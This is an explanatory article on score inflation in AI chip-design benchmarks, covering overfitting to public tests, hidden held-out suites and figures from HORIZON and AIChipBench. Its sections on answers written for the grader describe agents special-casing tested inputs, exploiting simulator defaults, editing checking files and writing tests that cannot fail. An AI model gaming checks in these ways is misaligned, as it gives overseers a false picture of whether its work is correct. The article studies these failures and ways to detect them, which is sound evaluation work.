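# How AI agents inflate chip-design benchmark scores, and how to measure design quality fairly

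## How chip designs are made, tested and scored

Digital chip design turns a description of what a circuit should do into a layout that a factory can manufacture. Software has done much of this work for decades. AI agents now also do some tasks that engineers used to do themselves, namely writing the code that describes a circuit, choosing positions for its large blocks, and tuning designs that already work. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can edit files, run checks and revise its work. Researchers rank agents by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of design problems with automatic grading. A score can rise without the designs getting any better. Understanding how requires knowing what the graders check and at which point in the design process.

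### From a specification to a layout

Chip design starts with a specification in ordinary language. For example, a specification might describe a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, each between 0 and 255, and outputs 255 whenever the sum is larger. A plain 8-bit adder would wrap around instead, so 200 + 100 would give 44. Image hardware often needs the capped version because a pixel that gets too bright should stay white rather than turn dark.

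The designer next writes RTL (register-transfer level), which is code that says what a circuit computes and stores on each clock cycle. The usual language is Verilog, and the whole adder fits in a few lines:

```verilog
module sat_add8 (
  input            clk,
  input      [7:0] a, b,
  output reg [7:0] y
);
  wire [8:0] s = a + b;            // nine bits, to keep the carry
  always @(posedge clk)
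    y <= s[8] ? 8'd255 : s[7:0];   // carry set: output the maximum
endmodule
```

The sum `s` has one bit more than the inputs. That top bit, the carry, equals 1 exactly when the sum exceeds 255. On each clock tick, the register `y` takes either 255 or the lower eight bits of the sum.

A simulator then executes the RTL, while a testbench (a program that feeds inputs to the simulated circuit) compares the outputs with the correct answers. The adder has 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible input pairs, few enough to test them all, but most testbenches test only a sample. Suppose the designer has set the limit one too high, so that a true sum of 256 comes out as 0. Only 255 of the 65,536 pairs add up to 256. A testbench with 100 random pairs will miss the fault about 68% of the time, and one with 1,000 pairs about 2% of the time. A 64-bit adder has 2^128 input pairs, roughly 3 × 10^38, which is too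 many to simulate. Engineers who want certainty can run an equivalence check, a mathematical proof that two circuits behave identically, if they have a trusted circuit to compare against.

Circuits that store data are harder to test, because a fault may take several steps to affect the output. In *AIChipBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a small circuit of the kind that runs a language model and deliberately gave it such a fault. Its stored data became incorrect at the second step, but it kept selecting the correct token (the piece of text produced at each step) until the sixth. A test that compared only the first five tokens would have missed the fault.

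Next, in synthesis, a tool translates the RTL into a network of logic gates, choosing each gate from a library of cells that the factory can make. In the adder, stopping at 255 takes only eight OR gates, because 255 is eight ones in binary and each output bit is the sum bit OR the carry. The tool can now estimate area and speed, but the wires have not been laid out yet.

Place and route supplies them. According to its documentation, OpenROAD, a widely used open-source tool for this part of the flow, first sets the chip's outline, pins and power grid, then places the macros (large fixed blocks such as memories) and after them the ordinary cells. It then builds the network that carries the clock signal and routes the remaining wires. Finally, it calculates the resistance and capacitance of the wiring and checks the timing again. The little adder has no macros, but a processor may have more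 than a hundred, and their positions constrain every later step.

The timing check finds the slowest path between two registers. In a simple version of the adder, this is the path of a carry that starts at the lowest bit, ripples up through all eight and then passes through an OR gate. Slack is the time left between the signal's arrival and the next clock tick. If the signal arrives late, slack is negative and the circuit cannot run at the intended speed. An OpenROAD tutorial gives an example using Ibex, a small open-source processor. With a target clock period of 17.4 nanoseconds, the worst slack was −0.99 nanoseconds, so the chip as laid out would need a period of about 18.4 nanoseconds. The design took up 191,262 square microns, and the tool estimated its power at 32.5 milliwatts, with 81% used by the logic gates and the rest by the registers.

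### Correctness and quality

Graders produce two kinds of score from all this. A pass rate is the share of problems for which a submission passes the tests. Since a language model can give a different answer each time, researchers usually report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers passes. Liu, Pinckney and colleagues (2023), in *VerilogEval*, estimate it by drawing n answers per problem, counting the c that pass, and averaging

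pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

over all problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With five answers of which two pass, pass@1 is 0.4 and pass@3 is already 0.9. The k matters a great deal, then, when two papers quote a "pass rate".

The other kind of score is PPA (power, performance and area), the usual measure of how good a correct design is. It has no single right answer. The rippling adder uses few gates but is slow, because each bit waits for the carry from the bit below. Other adders use extra gates to compute many carries in parallel and finish sooner. Which is better depends on where the adder will be used and how much time, power and area the designer can spare.

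Song, Swope and colleagues (2024) quantify this trade-off in *CircuitVAE*. Their program searched for 64-bit adders that minimise the cost ω × delay + (1 − ω) × area, with delay in tenths of a nanosecond and area in hundreds of square microns. The weight ω expresses how much the designer cares about speed. The table applies the formula to the typical adder found at each of three weights.

| 64-bit adder | Area (µm²) | Delay (ns) | Cost at ω = 0.33 | Cost at ω = 0.66 | Cost at ω = 0.95 |
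|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 449 | 0.465 | 4.54 | 4.60 | 4.64 |
| Medium | 572 | 0.360 | 5.02 | 4.32 | 3.71 |
| Fast | 860 | 0.333 | 6.86 | 5.12 | 3.59 |

Each adder has the best value in one column. The fast adder takes up 50% more area than the medium one and has 7.5% less delay. That is a very bad trade-off in most of a chip, but it may be a good one on the path that limits the chip's clock. None of the three adders beats another on both area and delay. Engineers call a set of such designs a Pareto front. A new design is an unambiguous improvement on an existing one only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

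Even then, the claim covers only the measures compared. *PrefixRL* (2022), an earlier project on adders, plotted Pareto fronts for area and delay and left power to future work. Wang and colleagues use thresholds instead of a weighted sum: an agent's revision of a working design counts as improved if it stays correct, runs at least 5% faster and uses at most 2% more logic. They report energy but don't use it to decide whether a design has improved. These choices are reasonable, but others that are also reasonable could reverse a ranking.

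### What the main benchmarks ask for

VerilogEval, which Liu and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA released in 2023, has 156 problems from HDLBits, a teaching website for Verilog. A typical problem asks for a module that reverses the order of eight bits. None of the problems requires the answer to use another module. The grader simulates each submission alongside a known correct solution and compares their outputs on hand-made inputs and on random inputs that last from a few hundred to several thousand clock cycles. The original suite asked models to complete code, and *Revisiting VerilogEval* (2024) added tasks that start from a specification.

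*RTLLM* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) collects 30 designs, from counters up to a simplified processor, and a later version has 50. Each comes with a description, a testbench and a reference design written by a human. One is a plain 8-bit adder, similar to the example above, whose reference design has 26 lines of code and 58 cells after synthesis. The benchmark sets three goals in order: the code must synthesise without errors, it must pass the testbench, and its PPA should compare well with the human reference. Lu and colleagues state that their testbenches sample a reasonable number of cases and that passing them all does not guarantee a correct circuit.

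These problems are tiny by industrial standards, and models soon did well on them. Pinckney, Deng and colleagues (2025) responded with a larger and harder suite, CVDP, in *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems*. About 35 hardware engineers wrote 1,313 problems, of which 783 passed quality checks. They fall into 13 categories. Besides writing RTL from a description, a model may have to complete or modify existing code, combine modules, fix bugs, write parts of a testbench, or answer questions about a design. For 617 of the problems, the model gets everything in one prompt. The other 166 come as small repositories, where an agent can browse the files and run tools. The best model of mid-2025 passed 34% of the single-prompt code-writing problems on the first attempt.

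CVDP also separates the testbench, which a model may see or write, from the harness, which consists of the scripts and tests that produce the score. Its rules require the harness to stay hidden. Wang and colleagues divide the tests into public and held-out sets. Their agents can see results from the public tests while they work, but never from the held-out tests, which decide the final score.

*ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 44 modules that are closer to real designs than those in earlier benchmarks. Six build on smaller modules, and nine come from open-source processors. The average module has 439 cells, compared with 31 in the second version of VerilogEval. The suite also has 89 debugging problems, made by planting faults in working code, and 132 tasks that involve writing a reference model, a Python or C++ program that predicts what the hardware should do. Verification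 engineers check designs against such programs. The grader tests answers to the Verilog tasks with hand-picked corner cases and more than 1,000 random inputs. In January 2026, the best single model passed 31% of the Verilog tasks on its first try. Agents from mid-2026 later completed the suite.

Macro placement has its own benchmark suites. The input is a synthesized circuit, with the sizes and connections of its blocks, and the answer is a list of coordinates. Common test circuits come from placement contests of the 2000s and from open processor designs such as Ariane, whose usual test version has 133 memory blocks. The score is often an estimate of total wire length, because finishing every candidate layout would take too long.

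A few newer benchmarks cover the whole design flow. In *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents take a small processor from RTL to a final layout with commercial tools, then scored the design, the stages completed and the cost. Agents that made similar progress on the design differed in cost-efficiency by a factor of up to 141, which a pass rate would not show.

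### One answer and many attempts

The first benchmarks tested a model that reads a problem and writes one answer. An agent instead works in a loop, as described in *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde, 2026). The model receives the problem and instructions, and replies with commands. A program runs the commands and returns their output. The model reads the output and issues more commands until it signals that it has finished. An agent working on the adder might compile its code, simulate it, see that 200 + 56 gave 0 instead of the expected 255, and correct the limit.

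Repeated attempts can raise a score even if the model stays the same. If a model's single answer passes 30% of the time, at least one of ten independent attempts will pass 97% of the time. An agent also gets error messages to learn from, so its attempts should do better than independent ones. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result so far after each round of editing and testing. It warns that even its first-round figure is not a model's pass@1, because that round already includes a whole agent session.

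However, tools do not help every model. On the repository problems of CVDP, Yubeaton and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 36.7% without tools to 43.5% with them, while Kimi K2.5 fell from 34.1% to 21.7%. Many of Kimi's runs crashed. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 42.4% with basic instructions and 47.6% with stricter ones that made it read every file and plan before editing. These models are from early 2026, and newer ones do better, but their scores also depend on the instructions they are given. *System Evaluation and Red-Teaming* (2026), a chapter in a Harvard textbook on computer architecture, argues that a score measures the whole system, including the prompts, retries and tools.

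Each attempt takes longer on a large design. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, a full round of validation and synthesis takes 162 minutes on the reference design, so an agent has time for four complete rounds within the 12-hour limit. An agent working on the 8-bit adder could run thousands in that time. Success on small problems, where feedback is fast, may therefore be weak evidence of success on large ones.

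### Score inflation

Score inflation is the part of a score that does not reflect the ability or quality the score is taken to show. Suppose an agent's designs pass the tests on 80 of 100 problems, but fuller tests would expose faults in 12 of those 80. The score of 80 accurately counts the designs that passed the original tests, but it overstates the number of correct designs by 12. The amount of inflation therefore depends on what the score is claimed to show. A paper can report a result accurately in a table and inflate it in the abstract by presenting every design that passed as correct.

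Benchmark scores can be inflated in several ways. An agent that sees test results while it works may fit its design to those tests and leave faults that other tests would find. It may also tailor its output to the grader, for instance with an "adder" that only looks up the right answers for the input pairs in the testbench. A model may have seen the problem or its solution in training, which is called contamination, and recall an answer it could not have worked out. If the score relies on a poor proxy, a quick measurement used in place of the finished chip's quality, it can improve while the chip does not. A weak reference design makes an ordinary submission look like a large PPA gain. A system can also outscore its rival because it got more attempts, better tools or an easier version of the task.

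## Designs fitted to the tests an agent can see

An agent debugging a circuit runs the public tests, reads which ones failed, edits the code and runs the tests again. Overfitting occurs when this loop produces a design that does well on those tests but worse on new cases of the same kind. Ordinary debugging uses the same loop and the same failure messages, so a perfect public score doesn't show whether the agent overfitted. A repair that removes the cause of a failure also corrects untested inputs, whereas an overfitted repair corrects few inputs beyond the tested ones.

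### Three repairs to one adder

The 8-bit adder from the previous section again has its limit set one too high, so 255 of the 65,536 input pairs give 0 instead of 255. The agent has 100 random public tests, one of which uses an affected pair, 200 and 56. Each repair in the table raises the number of passing tests from 99 to 100.

| Repair | Public tests passed | Input pairs still wrong | Chance that 1,000 new random pairs expose a fault |
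|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the limit by one | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Cap a sum of 256 only when the first input is the larger | 100 of 100 | 128 | 86% |
| Output 255 for the inputs 200 and 56 | 100 of 100 | 254 | 98% |

The middle repair is based on a wrong guess about the cause, and the bottom one is written for the grader. The next section discusses answers written for the grader. An agent that sees only its public score has no reason to prefer the top repair to the other two.

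Simply retrying can have the same effect. The probability that n random tests all miss a fault affecting a fraction f of the inputs is (1 − f)^n. If the fault affects 1,000 of the 65,536 input pairs, 100 tests miss it about 21.5% of the time. If the agent writes up to ten versions, each with a fault of that size in a different place, and stops at the first one that passes, the chance that a faulty version passes is 1 − (1 − 0.215)^10, or about 91%. Each test is as accurate as before, but a pass is now much weaker evidence that the design is correct, because the agent used the tests to choose which design to submit.

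An equivalence check avoids relying on a sample of test inputs. In *NotSoTiny* (2025), a benchmark for Verilog generation, a solver searches for any input on which the submission and the reference produce different outputs. If the circuit stores data, the check proves equivalence only for input sequences up to a set length.

Most benchmarks rely on testbenches, which can miss many faults. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (Li, Mandell and Pan, 2026) cites a finding that 44.2% of model-written designs that pass all of RTLLM's testbenches fail formal verification. A testbench's reliability also depends heavily on who writes it. *NoTB* (2026) tested a fixed pool of answers to CVDP problems, written by four families of language models. When the answers from all four families behaved alike in simulation, that agreement was a correct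 signal between 43% and 84% of the time, depending on which model had written the testbench. These figures suggest that an agent working against a typical testbench could settle on many different wrong designs that pass. They don't measure overfitting, since a model can write a faulty design without ever seeing the tests.

### HORIZON's perfect score

In June 2026, Yu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported that their agent system, HORIZON, had completed four benchmark suites. A person starts a HORIZON run by writing a text file with the goal, background knowledge and the condition for a pass. One agent turns this file into working instructions and an evaluator, a program that runs the benchmark's own harness. A second agent, which uses the model GPT-5.3, then works without human help. It edits the design in a repository managed by git (software that records every change), runs the evaluator and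 reads the output. The system saves the design if it passes; otherwise it logs the failure and the agent tries again. The score is the best result so far, so it cannot fall.

| Suite | Passed after first iteration | Iterations needed to finish | Tokens (millions, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval, version 2 | 86.2% | 2 | 2.0 |
| RTLLM, version 2 | 78.0% | 2 | 1.3 |
| ChipBench | 20.0% | 5 | 2.8 |
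| CVDP, nine categories | 23.9% | 1 to 82 | 203.9 |
| All suites | 47.8% | up to 82 | 209.9 |

Every row ends at 100%. Three of the CVDP categories ask for parts of testbenches, not circuits. Code completion, where the agent fills in missing parts of a module, used the most tokens, at 56 million, or more than a quarter of the total. It started at 3.2% and took 82 iterations to finish. About 91% of all tokens were cached input, which is text that the model's provider had already processed and charges less to process again.

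The 100% score on ChipBench includes one task that never passed. Yu and colleagues traced the failure to a mismatch between the task's description and its test harness, and counted the task as solved.

Five months earlier, the best single models on ChipBench's Verilog tasks had passed 30.74%. Some of the gap between that score and HORIZON's 100% is probably ability, because GPT-5.3 came out after the models in the January test, but the two scores also measure different things. In the ChipBench test, run by a separate team (Yu and colleagues), Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Flash tied at 30.74% pass@1 and got no test results. Even with ten answers per task, Opus reached only 40.74%. HORIZON's agent got several rounds of detailed failure reports on the same tests, and its score counted only the best version. After the first round it had passed 20.0% of the tasks, less than the best January models,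 perhaps because an agent that expects more rounds can leave its debugging for later.

The two teams also average their results differently. The 30.74% is the mean of the pass rates in three task categories, so the six hierarchical designs together count as much as nearly five times as many self-contained ones. HORIZON's figure is the share of all tasks passed. This matters less than the difference in feedback, but it is another reason not to subtract one number from the other.

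Both figures are useful. The January figure estimates how often a model gets a design right without help, while the June figure shows how many tasks an agent can pass when it can keep consulting the grader.

In the CVDP tasks, Yu and colleagues' agent could read the simulator's messages, the evaluation logs and the traces of each failure, all from the harness that decided its score. They warn of "over-solving", in which the agent shapes its circuit around the failures it has seen and neglects the intended behaviour. A pass may then mean only that the design "satisfies the visible harness under the exposed traces". They don't estimate how often this happened, and they couldn't have done so from these scores because the experiment had no held-out tests. The 100% score is best read as an upper limit on the share of correct designs.

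Some indirect evidence suggests that the true share is lower. Li and colleagues list six ChipBench tasks and three VerilogEval tasks in which the description contradicts the testbench, so a design can pass them only by departing from the description. An engineer who noticed the contradiction would ask which version the customer wanted. HORIZON excused one ChipBench task and passed everything else in both suites. If the list is right and HORIZON used the same versions of the tasks, at least eight of its passes came from following the testbench over the description. This arrangement was not unusual, as Li and colleagues add that two earlier agent systems, MAGE and ACE-RTL, also debugged against the testbench used to grade them.

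Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026), in *ChipArc*, tested a system that hides the testbench's source code from the agent and limits how much of the testbench's output it can read. Using the model Kimi K3, the system solved 38 of 43 ChipBench tasks on average. This result is only loosely comparable with HORIZON's, because the model and the budget also differ. But if six tasks contradict their testbenches, some of the gap between the two scores may come from tasks that an agent can pass only with a good view of the grader.

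ChipArc still submits a design as soon as the official tests accept it, so Wang and colleagues checked 448 of its designs that had passed on CVDP. They reran the testbenches with different random inputs and compared 216 of the designs with trusted references. They found that 31 designs, or 7%, were functionally wrong. The true number may well be higher, because more than half the designs had no reference. New tests built from the counterexamples rejected 22 of the 31. When the team rescored every system with these tests, the ranking stayed the same. On this evidence, the official tests modestly overstate how many designs are correct but still rank the systems correctly.

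### A benchmark with hidden final tests

Wang and colleagues (a different team from ChipArc's) designed AIChipBench, a November 2026 benchmark, to keep debugging and grading separate. In its correctness track, agents build a decoder, the circuit that runs a language model. At each step a decoder reads one token, computes a score for every possible next token, and stores some results for later steps. The track's twelve tasks cover seven decoders from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The reference designs have between 6,843 and 31,884 lines of RTL, compared with 26 for the plain adder in RTLLM. In half the tasks the agent adapts a working accelerator. In the other half it gets the module interfaces, some arithmetic parts and supporting files, but no decoder. Each attempt has a time limit of five to 30 hours, depending on the task, as well as limits on tool calls and output.

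A benchmark like this needs an exact definition of the right answer. Language models usually compute with fractional numbers, and two reasonable circuits could round them differently. Wang and colleagues therefore convert each model to integers and fix every choice that could change a result, such as the rounding rule and the order in which numbers are added. The result is a program that they call the integer oracle. For each step t it computes

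(z_t, s_(t+1)) = F(x_t, p_t, s_t; W)

where x_t is the token, p_t is its position in the text, s_t is the stored data and W is the model's weights. The outputs are z_t, the scores for the next token, and s_(t+1), the updated stored data. A circuit is correct only if it reproduces both to the last bit. Agents can ask the oracle for answers while they work, but they can't read its code.

When the agent submits, the evaluator freezes the code and grades a clean copy. The design has to pass every gate: an integrity check on protected files, the full public suite, the held-out suite, synthesis and, in ten of the twelve tasks, limited safety checks on the circuit's controller. The held-out suite uses new weights and token sequences, and it creates situations that the public tests mostly avoid. The public tests begin with an empty store, reset the circuit before its first use, and supply memory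 that always responds at once. The held-out tests start partway through a text, reset the circuit after it has been in use, and make the memory respond late. The circuit's documented behaviour covers all of these situations, so a correct design should handle them.

Four agents, using OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Astra 6 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, each made 472 attempts. The table compares their results under the public tests alone with their results under the full evaluation.

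| Agent | Passed every public test | Passed every gate | Rejected despite passing the public tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol 5.6 | 314 | 289 | 25 (8%) |
| Opus 5.5 | 303 | 264 | 39 (13%) |
| Astra 6 | 286 | 235 | 51 (18%) |
| Fable 5.1 | 261 | 228 | 33 (13%) |
| All four | 1,164 | 1,016 | 148 (13%) |

The public tests passed 148 designs that still failed the full evaluation, 115 of them on the held-out suite. Over all 1,888 attempts, the success rate would have been 61.7% on the public tests alone, compared with 53.8% in the full evaluation. This difference of about eight percentage points is score inflation. The inflation varies between agents, so Astra's lead over Fable shrinks from 25 designs on the public tests to seven in the full evaluation. The four agents rank in the same order on both measures, but the order might change if their scores were closer.

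### Right output, wrong state

Many of these faults involve stored state, the data that a circuit carries from one step to the next. The small faulty decoder from the previous section shows how such a fault can go unnoticed for several steps.

That decoder keeps a cache, which is a table that later steps read. Each token should add one entry. The decoder passes each result to the next module, which may be busy for a few clock cycles. A correct design writes the entry once, when the next module takes the result. The faulty design writes an entry on every cycle it spends waiting. By the second step, its cache held four entries instead of two. That step's output was still correct, because the extra entries affect only the later steps that read them. At the fifth step, the scores for the four possible tokens were 12, 12, −6 and −5 instead of 13, 12, −6 and −6, but the circuit still chose the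 right token.

As an experiment, Wang and colleagues wrote a repair for this decoder based only on its outputs. It stopped the repeated writing of data but let the count of entries keep rising. Every output in the public tests became correct, but the stored count was still wrong. The design failed four of the five held-out cases, and two of the 31 steps in those cases never finished. Like the adder's middle repair, but in a more realistic setting, this repair removed the visible symptom and left much of the fault in place.

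### Regrading the accepted designs

The held-out suite is also finite. To find out what it had missed, Wang and colleagues took 144 frozen submissions for three of the decoders, including 69 that the evaluator had accepted, and ran each on eight new token sequences. Each design had 32 runs because it processed every sequence under four conditions: the new sequence alone, a start partway through a text, a reset after use, and slow memory.

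Of the 69 accepted designs, 45 failed at least one run within the 32 steps that their tasks had required. Yet 2,123 of the 2,208 runs, or 96%, were exact in every output and every stored value. The 85 failed runs were spread across the 45 designs, fewer than two each on average, so most designs can be faulty even when few runs fail. If every run had failed independently at the overall rate of 3.8%, only about 28% of designs would have passed all 32 runs, compared with the 35% that did. Someone comparing two agents may care about the 96%, but someone about to manufacture the chip needs a design with no faults.

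Slow memory accounted for 29 of the 85 failures, resets for 28, starts partway through a text for 19 and new tokens alone for only nine. In 17 of the failed runs, every output was correct for all 32 steps and only the stored data was wrong, so a 32-step test that compared only outputs would have missed these failures.

Wrong stored data nearly always leads to a wrong output eventually. When Wang and colleagues extended the runs to 256 steps, the stored data went wrong before any output did in 482 of them. All but 12 of these later produced a wrong output, typically four steps after the stored data went wrong. Checking the stored data finds faults sooner, but a 48-step output test catches all 85 of the runs that the stored-data test catches in 32 steps.

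The figure of 45 out of 69 may partly reflect a tougher test, rather than designs that had only narrowly passed the old one. In the slow-memory condition, the memory could take up to 256 clock cycles to respond, compared with one to three in the held-out suite. The new tests were still possible to pass, since the three reference designs stayed exact throughout. The figure also does not give the failure rate among all 1,016 accepted designs, because Wang and colleagues have no record of how the 144 submissions were chosen.

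### Hiding feedback also hides ability

AIChipBench includes an experiment that shows the drawback of trying to reduce overfitting by showing agents less. On three of the tasks, each agent worked on the same 32 problem instances under three kinds of feedback. In the first setting, a failed public test reported only wrong outputs. In the second, it also reported that the stored data was wrong, without saying where. In the third, it identified the first wrong value in the stored data, along with the expected value from the oracle. The held-out tests, time limits and starting files were the same in all three settings. Each row of the table covers 384 attempts.

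| Feedback from failed public tests | Passed every check the agent could see | Accepted | Visible passes that were rejected | Agent-hours per accepted design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs only | 219 | 144 | 34% | 13.4 |
| Notice that stored data is wrong | 252 | 208 | 17% | 9.3 |
| Location of the first wrong value | 314 | 295 | 6% | 6.5 |

Feedback that located the first wrong value raised every agent's acceptance rate on every task, by 25.0 to 46.9 percentage points over output-only feedback. A benchmark that reported only wrong outputs would have scored the same four agents at 37.5% overall instead of 76.8%. Engineers can normally inspect the inside of a circuit in simulation, so the higher figure is probably the better guide to how useful these agents would be at work.

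The fourth column is the most relevant to overfitting. With detailed feedback, acceptances rose by 151 and visible passes by only 95. Visible passes would have risen faster than acceptances if the feedback had mainly helped agents satisfy the visible tests. Part of the difference arose because agents in the output-only setting couldn't see the checks on stored data, and 20 of their 75 rejected designs failed those checks when the grader turned them on. But even among the 199 output-only designs that passed the full public suite, 28% were rejected, against 6% with the most detailed feedback.

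In one attempt, Sol 5.6 worked on a small decoder with feedback only on the decoder's outputs. After about five hours, it submitted a design that passed all 1,384 visible checks. The same public suite found six failures when it included the checks on stored data. The held-out suite found one more failure among 96 cases, and the evaluator rejected the design.

The extra detail helped mostly with repair. Agents found their stored-data faults about as often with a bare notice (142 of 169 attempts) as with an exact location (151 of 166), but they repaired only 87 with the notice and 123 with the location. This is what one would expect from real debugging, because an agent that knows which value went wrong first can work back to the cause. An agent that sees only a bad output several steps later has to guess, and some guesses will fix only the symptom.

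An evaluator can give an agent detailed feedback and still get a meaningful final score if the feedback comes only from public tests, not from the tests that decide the score. Yu and colleagues are right that engineers work from logs and counterexamples too. AIChipBench's agents received plenty of feedback, all of it from the public tests. HORIZON's agent also received plenty, but it came from the tests that decided the score, so HORIZON doesn't show that detailed feedback is itself the problem.

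### Are these just bugs?

One could reasonably object to calling any of this overfitting. A decoder has thousands of lines of code, and human engineers also make mistakes with resets and slow memory. An agent that works for 12 hours and submits a design with one remaining fault has not necessarily exploited anything. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how language models exploit the tests in programming tasks, likewise states that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones "is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking". Its monitor flags a program only if the program copies specific values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers that would not work elsewhere.

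AIChipBench offers the objection some support. Wang and colleagues report diagnoses for 36 of the 148 designs that passed the public tests but failed later. They attribute 13 failures to faults in joining modules together, 13 to stored data or the rules for exchanging it, and ten to arithmetic. These are all ordinary circuit errors. Acceptance also fell as the task got harder. In an experiment where every attempt began from the same small accelerator, it dropped from 87.5% when one step had to be exact to 39.9% when 16 did. With a 50% larger budget, acceptance at 16 steps rose to 58.7%, which suggests that many of the failed agents had run out of time. In the feedback study, agents with the most information about the public tests had the smallest gap between public-test passes and acceptances.

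The regrading results don't belong on this list because they can't show whether agents fitted their designs to the particular tokens in the public tests. New tokens alone caused only nine of the 85 failures, but the 69 regraded designs had already passed a held-out suite with new tokens. Any design that depended on the old tokens would probably have failed that suite and never been regraded. The low number therefore shows that the held-out suite screened out such designs.

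The diagnoses have a similar limit, because they describe a circuit's fault but not how it arose. Suppose a design fails when memory is slow. The fault may have been in the first draft, where no public test exposed it. Or the agent may have begun with a sound controller and simplified it after seeing that the public tests still passed. The second case looks much more like overfitting, but both designs would fail the same held-out test and receive the same label. To tell them apart, somebody would have to read the agent's edits and check whether each one fixed a general fault or only the immediate test failure. AIChipBench reports no such analysis of the 148.

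The gap of eight percentage points can't isolate overfitting either, because AIChipBench's held-out tests cover harder conditions than its public tests, as well as being unseen by the agents. A cleaner experiment would randomly divide one large pool of tests, let the agent debug against one half, and grade it on both. The two halves would be equally hard on average, so any consistent gap would come from the agent's having worked against one of them. That gap would still include the effect of persistence from the adder example, where an agent keeps trying until a faulty version passes. ChipArc's reruns with new random inputs come close to this experiment, but its total of 31 wrong designs also includes faults found by comparison with references.

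A public pass rate that includes 148 rejected designs is too high whether the agents fitted their designs to the tests or made honest mistakes, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the bugs are honest mistakes, broader public tests that include slow memory and late resets would help agents find and repair them. AIChipBench's public suite is weak at exposing bugs, as it caught only three of 48 faults that the researchers planted. If agents are fitting their designs to the tests they can see, broader public tests will help less, because the agents will fit to those too, and only tests they have never seen will show how many designs are correct.

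## Answers written for the grader

An agent can also pass a test by submitting a tailored output, which is written to satisfy the grader's particular checks instead of the specification. The agent may add special cases for inputs it knows the grader will use, submit something that passes the checks but does no work, or change the files that do the checking. An overfitted design, by contrast, is a real attempt at the specification that generalises badly. More and better tests will expose an overfitted design, but they won't help if the agent has altered the program that reads their results.

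### Where tailoring begins

One practical test is whether the specification gives any reason for a line of code. For example, AIChipBench's decoders often have to divide a number by 256 and round the result. Ties go to the nearest even number, so 1.5 and 2.5 both become 2. Wang and colleagues list two of the public tests for this rule, which require an input of 128 to give 0 and an input of 384 to give 2. A draft that rounds ties towards zero would fail the second test, and the failure log would show that 384 gave 1.

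One agent might make a good repair by implementing the rule. Another might add one whenever a tie lands on an odd number. This agent has overfitted, because it looked for a rule but found one that works for every positive input and not for negative ones. The held-out tests include −384, which now gives 0 instead of −2. A third agent might add a line that outputs 2 when the input is 384. It passes the same two tests, but 896 gives 3 instead of 4. That line is tailored, because nothing in the specification singles out 384. All three agents worked from the same failure log, so using the log is not in itself a sign of cheating.

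Lookup tables are harder to judge by appearance. Designers use them constantly, and AIChipBench's own decoders use them to approximate computationally demanding functions. For the 8-bit adder, a table of all 65,536 answers is a correct design, and an equivalence check would confirm it. It uses 524,288 bits of storage for a very simple job, but a PPA score would show that excess area. A table of only the 100 tested pairs is tailored. If it outputs 0 for everything else, a single new random pair exposes it 99.8% of the time. Special-casing is much harder to catch when it covers up a small fault instead of replacing the whole design, as in the earlier repair that special-cased only the inputs 200 and 56.

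Sometimes the code alone isn't enough to tell whether an agent tailored its design to the grader. Some simulators start every register at 0, while others mark each register as unknown until the circuit writes to it. A physical register may start at 0 or 1, so a design with no reset can pass in the first kind of simulator and fail on a chip. The agent may have simply forgotten the reset, which is an ordinary bug, or it may have noticed that the simulator starts registers at 0 and deleted the reset to save area, which is tailoring. The finished files would be identical, so we could tell which happened only from the record of the agent's work. A monitor like the one in *Countdown-Code*, which looks for copied test values, would catch the line about 384 but not the missing reset.

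### Tests that cannot fail

In three of the CVDP categories that HORIZON completed, the agent writes parts of a testbench: the stimulus (the inputs), a checker that compares the outputs with the right answers, or assertions (statements that must hold on every clock tick). Empty work is easy to miss in these categories because a test that does nothing produces the same result as a test that found no errors.

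Here is a reasonable assertion for the capped adder:

```verilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) s[8] |=> y == 8'd255);
```

The assertion requires the output `y` to be 255 one clock tick after the carry `s[8]` is 1, so it can fail only after the carry has been 1. If the testbench uses only inputs below 128, their sum never exceeds 254 and the carry stays 0. The assertion then passes on every tick without ever comparing `y` with 255, which engineers call a vacuous pass. A plain adder that wraps around would also pass.

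The problem in this example is the test inputs. With random inputs from the full range, the carry would be 1 about half the time, and the same assertion would catch the wrapping adder almost immediately. Other assertions can never raise an error, whatever the inputs. One example is "If `y` exceeds 255, raise an error", because an eight-bit output cannot exceed 255. A grader can guard against both problems by counting how often each assertion's condition occurs and rejecting any assertion whose condition never occurs.

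A checker can also test nothing. If it takes its "expected" answer from the circuit's own output, it will always find a match. A weak grader runs the checker on a correct design, requires only that it raise no errors, and gives it full marks. A better grader also runs it on designs with known faults. Wang and colleagues tested AIChipBench's full evaluator this way, and it rejected 43 of 48 faulty designs and none of 56 correct ones. A checker that never reports an error would also have accepted all 56 correct designs, but caught none of the faulty ones.

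For HORIZON's test-writing tasks, the main evidence beyond the pass rate is coverage, the percentage of a design that the tests exercise. Yu and colleagues measured coverage for two of the three categories.

| What the agent wrote | Passed after first iteration | Passed at the end | Average coverage after first iteration | Average coverage at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | 47.8% | 100% | 86.5% | 97.9% |
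| Assertions | 79.1% | 100% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Checkers | 3.8% | 100% | not reported | not reported |

The stimulus tasks averaged 97.9% coverage because the agent, which had not been asked for full coverage, stopped work on each design as soon as CVDP's harness accepted the result. Yu and colleagues could have made coverage the condition for stopping, but they leave that to future work. With an average of 97.9%, every design could be missing about 2%, or nine in ten could have full coverage while the tenth has 79%.

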